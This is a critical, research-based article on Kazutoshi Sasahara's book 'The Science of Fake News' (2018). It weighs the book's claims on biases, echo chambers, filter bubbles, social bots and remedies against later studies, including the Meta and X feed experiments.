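# Kazutoshi Sasahara's "フェイクニュースを科学する" (The Science of Fake News, 2018)

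## The 2018 book and its explanation of why people share falsehoods

Kazutoshi Sasahara's *フェイクニュースを科学する* ("The Science of Fake News", 2018) is a short Japanese book for general readers about how hoaxes, conspiracy theories and propaganda spread online. Sasahara works in computational social science, the study of human behaviour using large digital records, simulations and online experiments. He focuses less on individual liars than on how people, platforms and the quantity of information affect one another, a system he calls an "information ecosystem".

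Sasahara came to the subject from physics. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo's profile *SASAHARA KAZUTOSHI*, he took two physics degrees and then, in 2005, a doctorate in general systems studies at the University of Tokyo. From 2012 he worked mostly in Nagoya University's department of complex systems science, the study of how many interacting parts produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. He spent April 2016 to March 2017 at Indiana University with the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, and so watched Donald Trump's election from the United States. In Nagoya University's *Researchers' VOICE No. 20*, he says that year drew him to the subject of fake news. He is now a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to *Kazutoshi Sasahara*, his entry in the Japanese researcher register researchmap.

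In December 2016 a man fired a gun in a Washington pizza restaurant. According to Shirasaki, the man had gone there to check a rumour among Trump supporters that leaked campaign emails tied Democratic officials to child prostitution on the premises. In Japan, a false report of an escaped lion spread after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, and the health website WELQ closed at the end of that year after publishing dangerous advice.

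Kagaku Dojin published the book in December 2018, at 191 pages, and Sasahara's pocket edition of *フェイクニュースを科学する* (2021), with additions and corrections, in July 2021, at 206. The later edition has five chapters:

1. What is fake news?
2. We who see only what we want to see
3. An information environment that shows only what we want to see
4. Infinite information, finite cognition
5. Prescriptions for fake news

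The National Diet Library's record of the 2018 edition lists the same five chapter titles in the same order as the revised edition, so the revisions are within the chapters. Sasahara also presented the argument in talks. One of them, *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み* (How Fake News Spreads, 2019), for a study group at Japan's communications ministry, uses the titles of chapters 2 and 3 as headings. The talks are the closest public outline of the argument outside the book, though they also cite studies from 2019, which the first edition cannot have used.

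### What counts as fake news

Sasahara starts from the Collins dictionary, which defines fake news as false, often sensational information spread in the form of news reporting. Because this definition alone isn't enough to count posts, *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み*, a second version of the talk from February 2020, adds two working definitions. The first is based on content, so an item is fake if a fact-checking organisation has rated it false. The second is based on source, so a post counts if it links to a site known for fabrication.

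Fact-checkers rate only claims that have already attracted attention, so the content definition leaves out falsehoods that nobody noticed. The source definition lets a researcher sort millions of posts by their links, but it counts a true article on an unreliable site as fake and leaves out a false one in a respectable newspaper. As a result, two studies of "fake news" that use different definitions can have almost no items in common.

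For sorting, Sasahara borrows a scheme of seven types that Claire Wardle drew up in 2017 for First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with false information:

- satire or parody, which means no harm but can still fool people
- false connection, where the headline or picture does not match the story
- misleading content, which uses information selectively to frame a person or issue
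- false context, meaning genuine material with a wrong date, place or explanation
- imposter content, which borrows the name of a real source
- manipulated content, such as a doctored photograph
- fabricated content, false from beginning to end

Several of these types need no invented facts, and the dictionary definition fits mainly the last few. Researchers have not settled the matter since. Sasahara (2024) wrote in *偽情報の問題の多様な観点*, a comment for a symposium at Keio University, that the issues and findings of research since 2016 were still not well organized.

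### The three layers

Sasahara summarizes the book in a 2019 page of authors' notes by Inui, Sasahara and Kawano. He defines the information ecosystem there as a network in which digital technology connects producers and consumers of information in complicated ways, amid various competing interests. By the 2019 talk, the argument has three layers.

Sasahara's explanation starts with individual weaknesses, which are cognitive biases and the influence of other people. Echo chambers (closed circles of like-minded users) and filter bubbles (feeds narrowed by algorithms that have learned a user's tastes) amplify these into weaknesses of the whole system. The surrounding context makes both worse. In the summary of the book, this context is information overload and the business of competing for attention. In the talks, Sasahara adds the automation and growing sophistication of fakes, with bots and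 deepfakes as examples.

The book claims that networks amplify people's biases. A bias too mild to matter in one person might do damage once a network has fed it back thousands of times. If that is right, neither lecturing individuals nor removing a few bad accounts will be enough.

In *フェイクニュース生成・拡散のメカニズム*, Fujishiro (2021) credits Wardle with the same view as Sasahara, that the problem lies in the information ecosystem as a whole. Fujishiro also cites Yochai Benkler's work on how television and radio help spread falsehoods. Sasahara's account seems underdeveloped on this point, since his diagram includes carriers of information and ordinary news, but none of its three layers is about the press.

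### True and false news on Twitter

The first research result in both talks is that false news travels faster, farther and in greater quantity than true news. It comes from *The Spread of True and False News Online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in *Science* in March 2018. They took claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged, searched Twitter's archive from 2006 to 2017 for posts making those claims, and rebuilt the "cascades", or unbroken chains of retweets that each began with a single original post. They had about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people shared the claims more than 4.5 million times.

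True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people spreading falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so follower counts cannot explain the gap. After controlling for followers, account age and activity, the researchers found that false claims were still 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. They suspected that false claims spread further because they were more novel. False claims differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

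Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*. They worried that the measures depend on one another, because a cascade that reaches more people will nearly always run deeper and spread wider. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. Structural differences remained when they applied the same method to another dataset, of videos, pictures, news stories and petitions, so the method does not erase every difference.

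The finding that false news in this sample spread to more people still stands. But the finding that its chains were deeper and broader adds nothing to the finding that they were bigger, and the shape of the chains gives no evidence of a special mechanism for lies. A false claim seems to spread like a true one that is somewhat more contagious. An earlier study of Weibo and Japanese Twitter, *Fake news propagates differently from real news even at early stages* (2020), reported a difference in how false and real news spread soon after the first posts. Juul and Ugander did not reexamine those data.

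The popular version omits most of these details. *デジタル時代を生き抜くための情報リテラシー*, a student guide from the University of the Ryukyus Library, says that false information spreads six times as fast as fact, without mentioning Twitter, fact-checked claims or the 1,500-person mark. Sasahara also makes an error in his slides, which list "topics that spread easily" from politics and urban legends down to natural disasters. The original paper orders these categories by the number of cascades in the data, which is different from how readily a given story spreads.

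A later study in the talks is harder to fit into the book's explanation, which traces the problem to biases common to all people. Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported in *Science* in January 2019 that 0.1% of users accounted for 80% of the sharing of fake news, which they defined by source. Older users and those on the far right shared more of it. Common biases may explain why fake news has an audience, but something else has to explain why so few people do most of the sharing.

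### From bias to sharing

A Japanese rumour from early 2020, that the coronavirus would cause a shortage of toilet paper, is a good test of the individual layer. The rumour came too late for the first edition, but Sasahara helped to study it and discussed it again in a 2023 talk, *ソーシャルデータを活用した社会課題の解決*.

Goromaru, Washio and Kobayashi (2022), in *悪影響を与える可能性のある誘導情報についての研究*, followed the toilet paper panic on Twitter from 28 January to 1 March. Users were already discussing stockpiles in January. Masks had run out, and people remembered the 1973 oil crisis, when shoppers had emptied shops of toilet paper. On 17 February the main Japanese media reported that a hoax had caused panic buying in Hong Kong. Panic buying began in Kumamoto on the evening of 27 February, and the next day shops sold out across the country.

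Sasahara describes biases as mental shortcuts that help people quickly find information that concerns them. The best known is confirmation bias, which he defines as gathering only information that fits one's opinions and ignoring the rest. This definition is too strong, since William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2009 and found that people chose information that supported their views about twice as often as information that contradicted them. In the toilet-paper case, the memory of 1973 made it easy to believe in a new shortage before anyone had seen an empty shelf.

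Sasahara next uses the term "availability heuristic" for the idea that the more often people see a claim in the news or online, the more correct it seems. Psychologists usually use that term for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and call the effect of repetition on belief "illusory truth". Yasuno, in *情報環境と認知的・社会的バイアス*, notes that repetition works even on people who know the right answer, though apparently less when they are considering whether a statement is correct than when they are considering whether it is interesting. Both effects fit the rumour. Goromaru and colleagues put much of the blame on pictures of empty shelves, which often accompanied reports denying a shortage.

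Sasahara also lists social factors, namely the bandwagon effect, pressure to conform, and homophily, the tendency to form ties with people like oneself. In *新型コロナの偽情報はなぜ拡散するのか*, a June 2020 essay on the Nagoya University site 情報玉手箱, he adds that social networks display everybody's reactions as counts of likes and retweets. There is good experimental evidence that such counts matter. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single artificial upvote, which raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average.

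The toilet-paper rumour doesn't fit the chain from bias to belief to sharing, however. Goromaru and colleagues found that people largely knew the claim was false, because they knew about 1973 and about Hong Kong, but they bought anyway. Sales jumped after warnings about the hoax multiplied. In the 2023 talk, Sasahara suggested that the warnings spread, people behaved rationally, and this may have produced the shortage. Someone who expects others to empty the shops has a reason to buy early, even if they don't believe the rumour.

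So the damage required publicity but not many believers, and the press supplied much of that publicity. In *データから見るフェイクニュース*, Toriumi puts the episode among hoaxes that the media spread, along with a more extreme one from April 2020, when a newspaper reported that the hashtag "Tokyo escape" was circulating on Twitter. Toriumi counted 28 posts with the tag in the six days or so before the article and 15,242 in the 24 hours after it.

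### Moral emotion

Emotions also spread from person to person. As evidence, Sasahara cites a 2017 study by William Brady and colleagues, *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Tweets with these words spread more among people of the same political leaning than between people of opposing leanings.

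This is a correlation, and it is disputed. In 2021, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn reexamined the idea on several sets of tweets. For comparison, they built a deliberately absurd model in which messages spread according to how many times they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Moral contagion did no better than this model. That doesn't prove moral language has no effect, but the 20% figure can't be generalized from one topic to another.

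Moral emotion can help explain why some posts spread, but Brady and colleagues did not sort their tweets into true and false, so their study gives no reason to think that it helps falsehoods spread more than true posts. Outrage may help a true report of a scandal just as much as an invented one.

### The backfire effect

Both talks also state as fact that people hold their worldview more strongly after encountering information that conflicts with it, and that this bias is especially strong among American conservatives. If people generally reacted this way, correcting falsehoods would be counterproductive.

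Sasahara cites a field experiment on Twitter that Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, and offered a random subset of each group money to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media and others on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

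The experiment was careful, but the researchers tested how partisan messages from bots affected political attitudes, not how people respond to corrections of false beliefs. A Republican can dislike seeing a month of messages from Democratic politicians and still accept a fact-check.

The claim about corrections goes back to Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested for this effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarised issues, where the effect ought to appear, and found it on none of them. Their paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, came out online in January 2018, eleven months before Sasahara's book. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire seems to be rare and that the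 main problem is that the benefit of a correction fades.

This is the weakest piece of psychology in Sasahara's account. Goromaru and colleagues still cited the effect as established in 2022, but in the toilet-paper data from the same paper, people accepted the correction and did the harmful thing anyway.

### Limited attention

Chapter 4 is about the mismatch between the endless supply of information and people's limited capacity to take it in. Menczer and the psychologist Thomas Hills give an everyday example in the Scientific American article *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It*. A man worried about Covid cannot read everything he sees, so he relies on friends he trusts, some of whom are wrong. In this way, overload pushes people towards the social influences and prior beliefs of the individual layer.

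Attention also helps explain why people share claims they don't believe. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2021 that Americans judged 18% of false headlines that suited their politics to be accurate, but would consider sharing 37% of them. They argued that much of the gap arises because people scrolling through a feed aren't thinking about accuracy. That result came too late for the first edition, and it fits chapter 4 better than chapter 2.

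The best-known mathematical argument at the time that information overload helps low-quality content spread came from a 2017 model by Xiaoyan Qiu, Menczer and colleagues. Simulated users either post something new or repost an item from a short feed, favouring items of higher quality. The advantage of high-quality items shrinks as more new material arrives and as the feed gets shorter. Qiu and colleagues reported that, with both set to levels estimated from real platforms, quality hardly affected how well an item spread. Co-author Diego Oliveira said in the news report *Information overload fuels 'fake news'* (2017) that "low- and high-quality information have the same chances to succeed".

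The authors retracted the paper in January 2019, a month after Sasahara's book appeared. They had found a software bug and a wrongly plotted figure. In the corrected figure, low-quality items did not become popular.

It is uncertain whether chapter 4 relies on the model. Sasahara does not cite it in his summary of the book or in either talk, where he mentions overload only as background. He would certainly have known it, since Menczer had been his host at Indiana and later co-wrote his simulation of echo chambers. If the chapter uses the model, the claim that overload alone gives junk an equal chance of spreading must be dropped. The authors stood by their other results, including the finding that a network separates good items from bad less well when it is crowded. An earlier model, published in 2012 by Lilian Weng, Menczer and colleagues, is unaffected. It shows that limited attention and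 the structure of the network are enough to make a few items hugely popular and let most die, even when no item is better than any other.

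## Echo chambers, filter bubbles and social bots: the mechanisms and later evidence

Chapter 3 covers echo chambers and filter bubbles. Sasahara (2022), in *SNSの中で“つくられる真実”と“対立する正しさ”*, an essay for the Japanese Psychological Association, explains that an echo chamber comes from whom you connect with, while a filter bubble comes from a filter that learns about you. If people see a narrow range of views mainly because of their choice of friends, changing a platform's algorithm won't widen that range much.

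### A simulated echo chamber

Sasahara studied echo chambers with a computer model that he built with Wen Chen, Filippo Menczer and others. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, which describes the model, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021, both too late for the book's first edition. A simpler version was already online as a demo in 2017. In the demo, ties between users run both ways, users see everything their neighbours post, and anyone who drops a tie picks a new one at random.

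In the full model, every user starts with a random opinion between -1 and 1, which Sasahara's essay interprets as running from liberal to conservative. Users see the latest posts from the people they follow, and each post carries its original writer's opinion. Four numbers govern what happens next:

- ε, the tolerance: a post is agreeable if its opinion is less than ε away from the user's own
- μ, the influence: how far a user moves towards the agreeable posts
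- p, the chance that a user reposts an agreeable post instead of writing a new one
- q, the chance that a user unfollows someone who posted or reposted a disagreeable post

At each step the program picks one user and updates that user's opinion:

new opinion = old opinion + μ × (average opinion of the agreeable posts − old opinion)

Suppose a user has an opinion of 0.2, with ε = 0.4 and μ = 0.5, and sees posts with opinions of 0.3, 0.5 and -0.4. The first two are 0.1 and 0.3 away, both less than ε, so they influence the user. Their average is 0.4, and the user's opinion moves halfway towards it, to 0.3. The third post is 0.6 away and has no influence, but with probability q the user unfollows whoever posted it and follows someone else.

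The new friend can be someone chosen at random, the original writer of a repost in the user's feed, or a recommended account that recently posted something the user agrees with. Users' opinions never move further away from posts they disagree with, so the model doesn't depend on the backfire effect.

With 100 users and a tolerance of 0.4, the network usually splits into two camps. Lower tolerance produces more camps, and high enough tolerance produces a single consensus. If users influence each other but never unfollow anyone, opinions may slowly form clusters while the network of ties stays the same. Unfollowing without influence slowly brings like-minded users together but doesn't change their opinions. When influence (μ) and unfollowing (q) are both above 0.1, the camps form much faster.

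All three ways of choosing friends lead to similar camps, but with recommendations the camps form more than twice as fast. Choosing friends from reposts doubles the number of closed triangles, in which a user follows two people and one of them also follows the other. The user can then receive the same opinion from both. Sasahara calls these triangles "echo devices" in his talks.

The researchers use "polarization" to mean only that opinions divide into separate, uniform groups. In the model, users move towards an average of what they read, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme user was at the start. The model therefore does not support the idea that echo chambers radicalise people.

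### How well the model fits Twitter

Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with retweets about American politics from the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. The retweets linked 18,470 users in two camps, one liberal and one conservative. They took the reposting rate and the length of the feed from the retracted 2017 paper on information overload. The errors behind the retraction don't seem to affect those two measurements. They searched for suitable values of μ and ε, and ran the simulation until its network was as segregated as the real one.

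The match in segregation is therefore not evidence for the model. The closed triangles are a better test, and their share in the simulation was consistent with the share on Twitter. The distances between users' opinions also looked similar, small within each camp and large between camps, although the researchers had to infer real opinions from the use of 20 hashtags. The version they fitted, in which users chose new friends at random, could not reproduce the few Twitter users with huge followings.

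The fitted value of μ, the strength of social influence, was 0.015, far below the 0.1 at which echo chambers form quickly in the model. Social influence on Twitter may therefore be much weaker than in those runs. Sasahara's essay suggests that simply using social networks naturally produces echo chambers, but this comparison does not support so strong a claim.

A simulation can show that a few ordinary habits are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they produced it in reality. Sasahara and colleagues mention an earlier model by Adam Henry and others in which people start out divided and merely avoid those who disagree with them, and that network also ends up divided. It is hard to tell from a snapshot of retweets whether a platform divided people or sorted people who were already divided.

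The researchers checked that people unfollow each other. In a month of tweets from 2020, about 18.5% of 16,317 users were, on average, losing friends faster than they added them. But this count doesn't show whether they unfollowed people over disagreements, as the model assumes.

The model also does not distinguish true posts from false ones, so Sasahara's claim that echo chambers are a hotbed of fake news needs other evidence. The paper itself cites an experiment in which like-minded people became more accurate and less polarised after exchanging information.

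### What tweets give away

Sasahara's own research on filter bubbles examines what an algorithm could learn about people from their tweets. In a study that Sasahara credits to the 2021 edition, his group recruited about 600 people through a survey company and collected their tweets with permission. The participants answered 12 either-or questions, such as whether they were married, drank alcohol or preferred dogs to cats. The group then used a machine-learning model to predict each answer from the text of the tweets. The predictions were right more than 60% of the time for seven of the questions, including those about gender and age group.

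A coin toss would be right half the time, so 60% is a modest result. For some traits it may not show any predictive ability, because if 60% of the participants drank, a program that always guessed "drinks" would do just as well.

One result from an earlier study is more impressive. In *Inference of Personal Attributes from Tweets Using Machine Learning*, Yo and Sasahara (2017) predicted which of ten occupations a Japanese Twitter user had with about 70% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. But they tested their models on only 20 accounts, an average of two per occupation.

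Tweets clearly carry some personal information, but whether platforms use such information to narrow what people see is a separate question. On this, Sasahara cites a 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, and says it shows that users' friends, not Facebook's algorithm, filter out politically diverse news. His summary slightly understates the algorithm's effect. Sasahara and colleagues describe the same study as finding that the algorithm also reduced the opposing news people saw, by about as much as their own choice of what to click did.

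The study was also limited to the small minority of users who stated their politics on their profiles. Even so, it supports chapter 3's claims about echo chambers better than its claims about filter bubbles.

### Bots and the difficulty of counting them

Social bots, which post or repost automatically, could make either environment worse. In his 2019 talk, Sasahara said that bots spread content quickly and target well-connected users, and that suspending them is an effective countermeasure. He relied on two studies published in journals weeks before the first edition, though both were already available as preprints.

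Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, collected about 3.6 million tweets around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. They classified nearly a third of the users as bots and attributed 23.6% of the posts to them. The bots were at the edge of the network but targeted its most connected humans. Bots produced the hashtags that linked independence with fighting and with shame at the Spanish government, and these hashtags appeared only among supporters of independence.

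However, the study examined inflammatory posts rather than false ones. Police violence on the day of the referendum was real, and when Stella and colleagues read a sample of tweets, they found that the bots mainly promoted headlines from news media. They measured what bots sent to people, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

The other study, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017), is closer to the book's subject. The researchers tracked 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 unreliable sites, from May 2016 to March 2017. They classified 6% of a sample of accounts as bots, and these accounts posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. Bots were especially active in the first seconds after an article appeared. They also mentioned popular users to attract attention, and one account sent Donald Trump the same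 false claim about illegal votes 19 times. People retweeted bots as much as they retweeted other people.

Sasahara's claim about suspending bots probably comes from a calculation in this study. When Shao and colleagues deleted the likely bots from their map of retweets, most of the unreliable articles disappeared too. Deleting the most influential accounts, which were mostly human, removed even more. But they deleted these accounts from old data, and on a live platform the owners of suspended accounts can open new ones.

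This seems to conflict with the *Science* study of true and false news, in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral concluded that people, not bots, explain why falsehoods spread faster. Shao and colleagues replied that the *Science* team had studied only fact-checked claims and had not considered bots that repost links from humans.

A more serious problem is that the accounts Shao and colleagues counted as bots may not have been bots. They used Botometer, a program from Menczer's group that scores each account from 0 to 1, and treated any account above 0.5 as a bot.

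In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts over three months. The chance that it scored a random bot higher than a random human was 0.93 for American politicians and a set of mostly English-language bots, but 0.76 for a sample of German politicians and only 27 German bots. Guessing would give 0.5. Scores also drifted over time. The weaker result in German is a reason to be cautious about using such tools on Japanese tweets.

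Even a good detector makes many mistakes when bots are rare. If 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the people will flag 135 bots and 85 people.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) went much further in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In April 2018, with the same cut-off of 0.5, Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. When they repeated a study of the followers of German political parties, Botometer flagged more than half of them. They inspected 109 of these accounts by hand, along with flagged accounts from other research, and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They also argued that counting bots this way is circular, because researchers who expect many bots choose a low cut-off and therefore find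 many.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), a group that included Menczer, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They objected that politicians' accounts don't represent ordinary users well, because staff often run them. They added that Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, while the critics had labelled some of those as human. They also pointed to bot studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts. But they conceded that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and that researchers have no consensus on how much influence bots have.

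The objection about politicians is fair, but it doesn't apply to the check of 109 party followers, which drew systematically on the accounts Botometer had flagged. The 6% and 31% figures are therefore unreliable as counts of automated accounts. The finding that a few very active accounts did much of the sharing is more reliable, and it agrees with Grinberg's study. If many of those accounts belong to committed people, suspending bots would achieve less than Sasahara suggested. The Catalan study used a different detector, so the criticism applies to it only indirectly. The dispute has become harder to settle because Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

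### Experiments on real feeds

Sasahara had become more cautious by May 2023, when he said in a talk to the communications ministry that there was too little evidence on how much harm echo chambers and filter bubbles do. Studies are hard to compare because they use different definitions and measures. The effects may be small or depend on context. Researchers often measure how one-sided people's sources are, but find it difficult to measure changes in thought and behaviour.

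*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024), which covers 129 studies, supports the point about definitions. Studies that began from homophily and used computational methods often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while those that looked at people's wider media use tended to challenge it. Sasahara's model and his maps of retweets belong to the first group. The maps don't show whether someone who retweets only one side also gets news elsewhere, such as from television.

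Two months after the talk, the first results arrived from a large collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources. Feeds did lean towards like-minded sources, but few users saw like-minded sources almost exclusively. Only about 7% of the median user's feed was about politics.

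For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers then reduced like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 volunteers. These users saw less material from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight measures, including belief in false claims and dislike of the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. This is the most direct evidence against the book's middle layer, because a less closed environment reduced exposure to misinformation without reducing belief in it.

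It does not refute the model, however. Three months is a short time to undo opinions formed over years, and the volunteers' friends kept their usual feeds, so the experiment couldn't detect changes that occur only when a whole network shifts. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded more narrowly that changing feeds can do only so much to reduce polarization.

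In another of the Meta experiments, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more untrustworthy content. The algorithm had apparently been filtering out some of it. Political attitudes did not change here either, as the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, notes in its interview with one of the researchers.

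Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025) used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more of these posts made people sadder and angrier, and exposure changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The tone of posts may matter more than whether they come from one's own side, which fits Sasahara's interest in moral emotion better than his account of closed environments.

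In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 participants. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the investigations into Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

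The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, said in its announcement of the study that the difference arose because users kept following the accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. This may also help explain why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds had no effect, since the researchers only switched the algorithm off.

Here the filter changed whom people connected with, which complicates the division between whom you connect with and what a filter has learned about you. The result fits better with Sasahara's 2023 talk, where he treated echo chambers and filter bubbles as parts of one feedback loop between what people see, think and engage with. But the algorithm moved opinion in one political direction, whereas a filter bubble should give people more of what they already like. The users' party loyalties did not change.

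## The book's remedies and its reception in Japan, 2018 to 2022

Page citations in Shirasaki's 2020 article on fake news and the media show that the closing pages of the 2018 edition deal with media literacy, fact-checking and AI that looks for false claims. In June 2019, Sasahara described similar remedies in more detail to a communications ministry study group on online platforms. The ministry published the minutes as *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第10回）* (2019).

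### Literacy, fact-checking and automated fakes

Sasahara wants media literacy lessons to teach the science of fake news, including the biases and network effects the book describes. He told the group that people should fear fake news but also know the scientific reasons for fearing it. In his slides, he proposed online courses for everyone from primary school pupils to the elderly. He thought older people might need them most, because Grinberg's American study found that they shared more fake news.

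Sasahara offered no evidence that such lessons work, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. People who knew the toilet-paper rumour was false still bought toilet paper, and a lesson on confirmation bias won't help the people Pennycook described, who share without paying attention.

Another speaker that day, Seo of Japan's Internet Media Association, described a more practical exercise. Primary school children read about a teacher who, perhaps not wanting to answer questions, "sneaked" off to the staff room through the back door of the gym. They then remove every guess and impression, leaving only the fact that the teacher went to the staff room. The children at least practise a skill, though Seo presented no test results either.

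Sasahara wanted a public archive of completed fact-checks that anyone could reuse, including to train AI. He cited Metafact as a model, a website where people submit claims, mostly about health and science, and scientists answer from published research. He admitted that requests there were piling up faster than answers, and suggested paying for the work through donations or crowdfunding.

He also wanted platforms to restrain "automated malice" and "patterned fakes". He argued that new fake news usually imitates old fake news, so AI should be good at spotting it.

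Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University told the meeting about a program his group had built with a fact-checking charity and the news app SmartNews. It ranks news stories by how much doubt people express about them on Twitter. Checkers who read the top 40% of the ranking would find about 80% of the doubtful claims. During the 2018 election for governor of Okinawa, the system helped find 69 doubtful claims, and outside tips brought the total to 94. Fact-checkers found that about half were accurate or nearly so.

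So the program is useful for deciding what to check, but a platform that automatically suppressed everything the program flagged would have hidden many true statements. Inui said it was almost impossible, with the technology of the time, for a machine to decide by itself what was fake.

Shirasaki lists several problems with fact-checking, and the most obvious is speed. On New Year's Eve 2016, a firework started a small fire at a German church, and a false story spread that Syrians had set the church on fire. People shared the false story 25,000 times in 28 countries, while a local reporter's detailed correction got 500 shares.

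Fact-checkers can also pick the wrong question. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* once checked a prime minister's claim that he had always discussed new security laws in his campaign speeches, and found that he had not mentioned them in 44 of the 64 speeches. Shirasaki thought the paper should have investigated why the government had rushed the laws through.

### Nudging people towards unexpected ties

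Sasahara's other remedy is to change whom people connect with. For an article in the newspaper *Nikkei* in June 2019, his laboratory started with a feed that followed 300 Democratic candidates in the United States. When the lab mixed in 10% dissimilar accounts, the information in the feed became more varied.

This is unsurprising, and it tests only the feed, not the people reading it. It is also hard to reconcile with the backfire effect, which Sasahara had presented as fact a few minutes earlier in the talk. If people generally reacted that way, adding opponents to their feeds would be a bad idea.

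Sasahara had refined the proposal by February 2020, when he spoke to a study group on AI and elections at the PHP think tank. He proposed that social networks protect users from excessive social influence and "nudge" them towards unexpected ties. A nudge is a design that encourages a choice while leaving people free to choose otherwise. An unexpected tie need not be with a political opponent, so this version partly avoids the conflict with the backfire effect.

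His example was Polyphony, a social network on which people post recordings of their voices. It hides the number of likes so that users are less influenced by the crowd. When it introduces users to each other, it uses sound to indicate how compatible they are. The developers had applied for a patent on this feature.

Sasahara's evidence for Polyphony was a list of memorable events. Users invented their own emoji culture, graduate students encouraged each other late at night, and a teacher kept pestering the students with likes. There were few angry pile-ups, which he attributed to the use of voices and a rule that allowed only one reply.

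Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the voices, the reply rule or the hidden counts prevented hostility. Graduate students and their teachers may be polite to each other anyway. A proper test, which Sasahara did not report, would assign people at random to versions of the network with and without each feature, then measure whom they connected with and what they believed.

Sasahara's own simulation of echo chambers gives another reason for caution about unexpected ties as a remedy. Users split into camps even when they chose new friends at random, and such ties can't do much if people drop them at the first disagreement.

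### Reviews, citations and official meetings

Reviews of the book and records of its use in teaching are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how critics and teachers received it. The clearest example of its academic use is Shirasaki's article, which draws on the book for points about confirmation bias, Russian trolls, personalised feeds and fact-checking, but does not take up the idea of an information ecosystem.

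Sasahara's invitations to the ministry and to PHP show that the organisers thought he was worth hearing, but not that he influenced anyone. The ministry's minutes record that members mostly asked him about platforms. One asked whether the 2015 Facebook study of friends and algorithms still held in 2019. Sasahara replied that filter bubbles could become a problem but did not seem very serious so far. He added that outsiders couldn't verify the study because Facebook's own researchers had used Facebook's data.

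Another member asked what data he would like from the platforms. He wanted as much as privacy allowed, and at least enough to reproduce published results. In closing, the chair thanked Inui and Sasahara for useful suggestions about how outsiders could check what platforms do, but did not mention the information ecosystem.

The group's final report, from February 2020, has a chapter on fake news and disinformation. According to the Disinformation対策フォーラム, a forum set up in response, the report recommended starting with voluntary measures by platforms and others in the private sector. The forum's organiser, the Safer Internet Association, announced in *Disinformation 対策フォーラム中間とりまとめの公表* (2021) that its approach would consist mainly of fact-checking and improving literacy.

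Sasahara had recommended both fact-checking and media literacy, but so had others. The ministry's group heard from a fact-checking charity in May 2019, a month before his talk. In July it heard from Mizukoshi, a University of Tokyo professor, on media literacy, according to *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第11回）* (2019). Nothing in these documents links the policy to Sasahara or his book.

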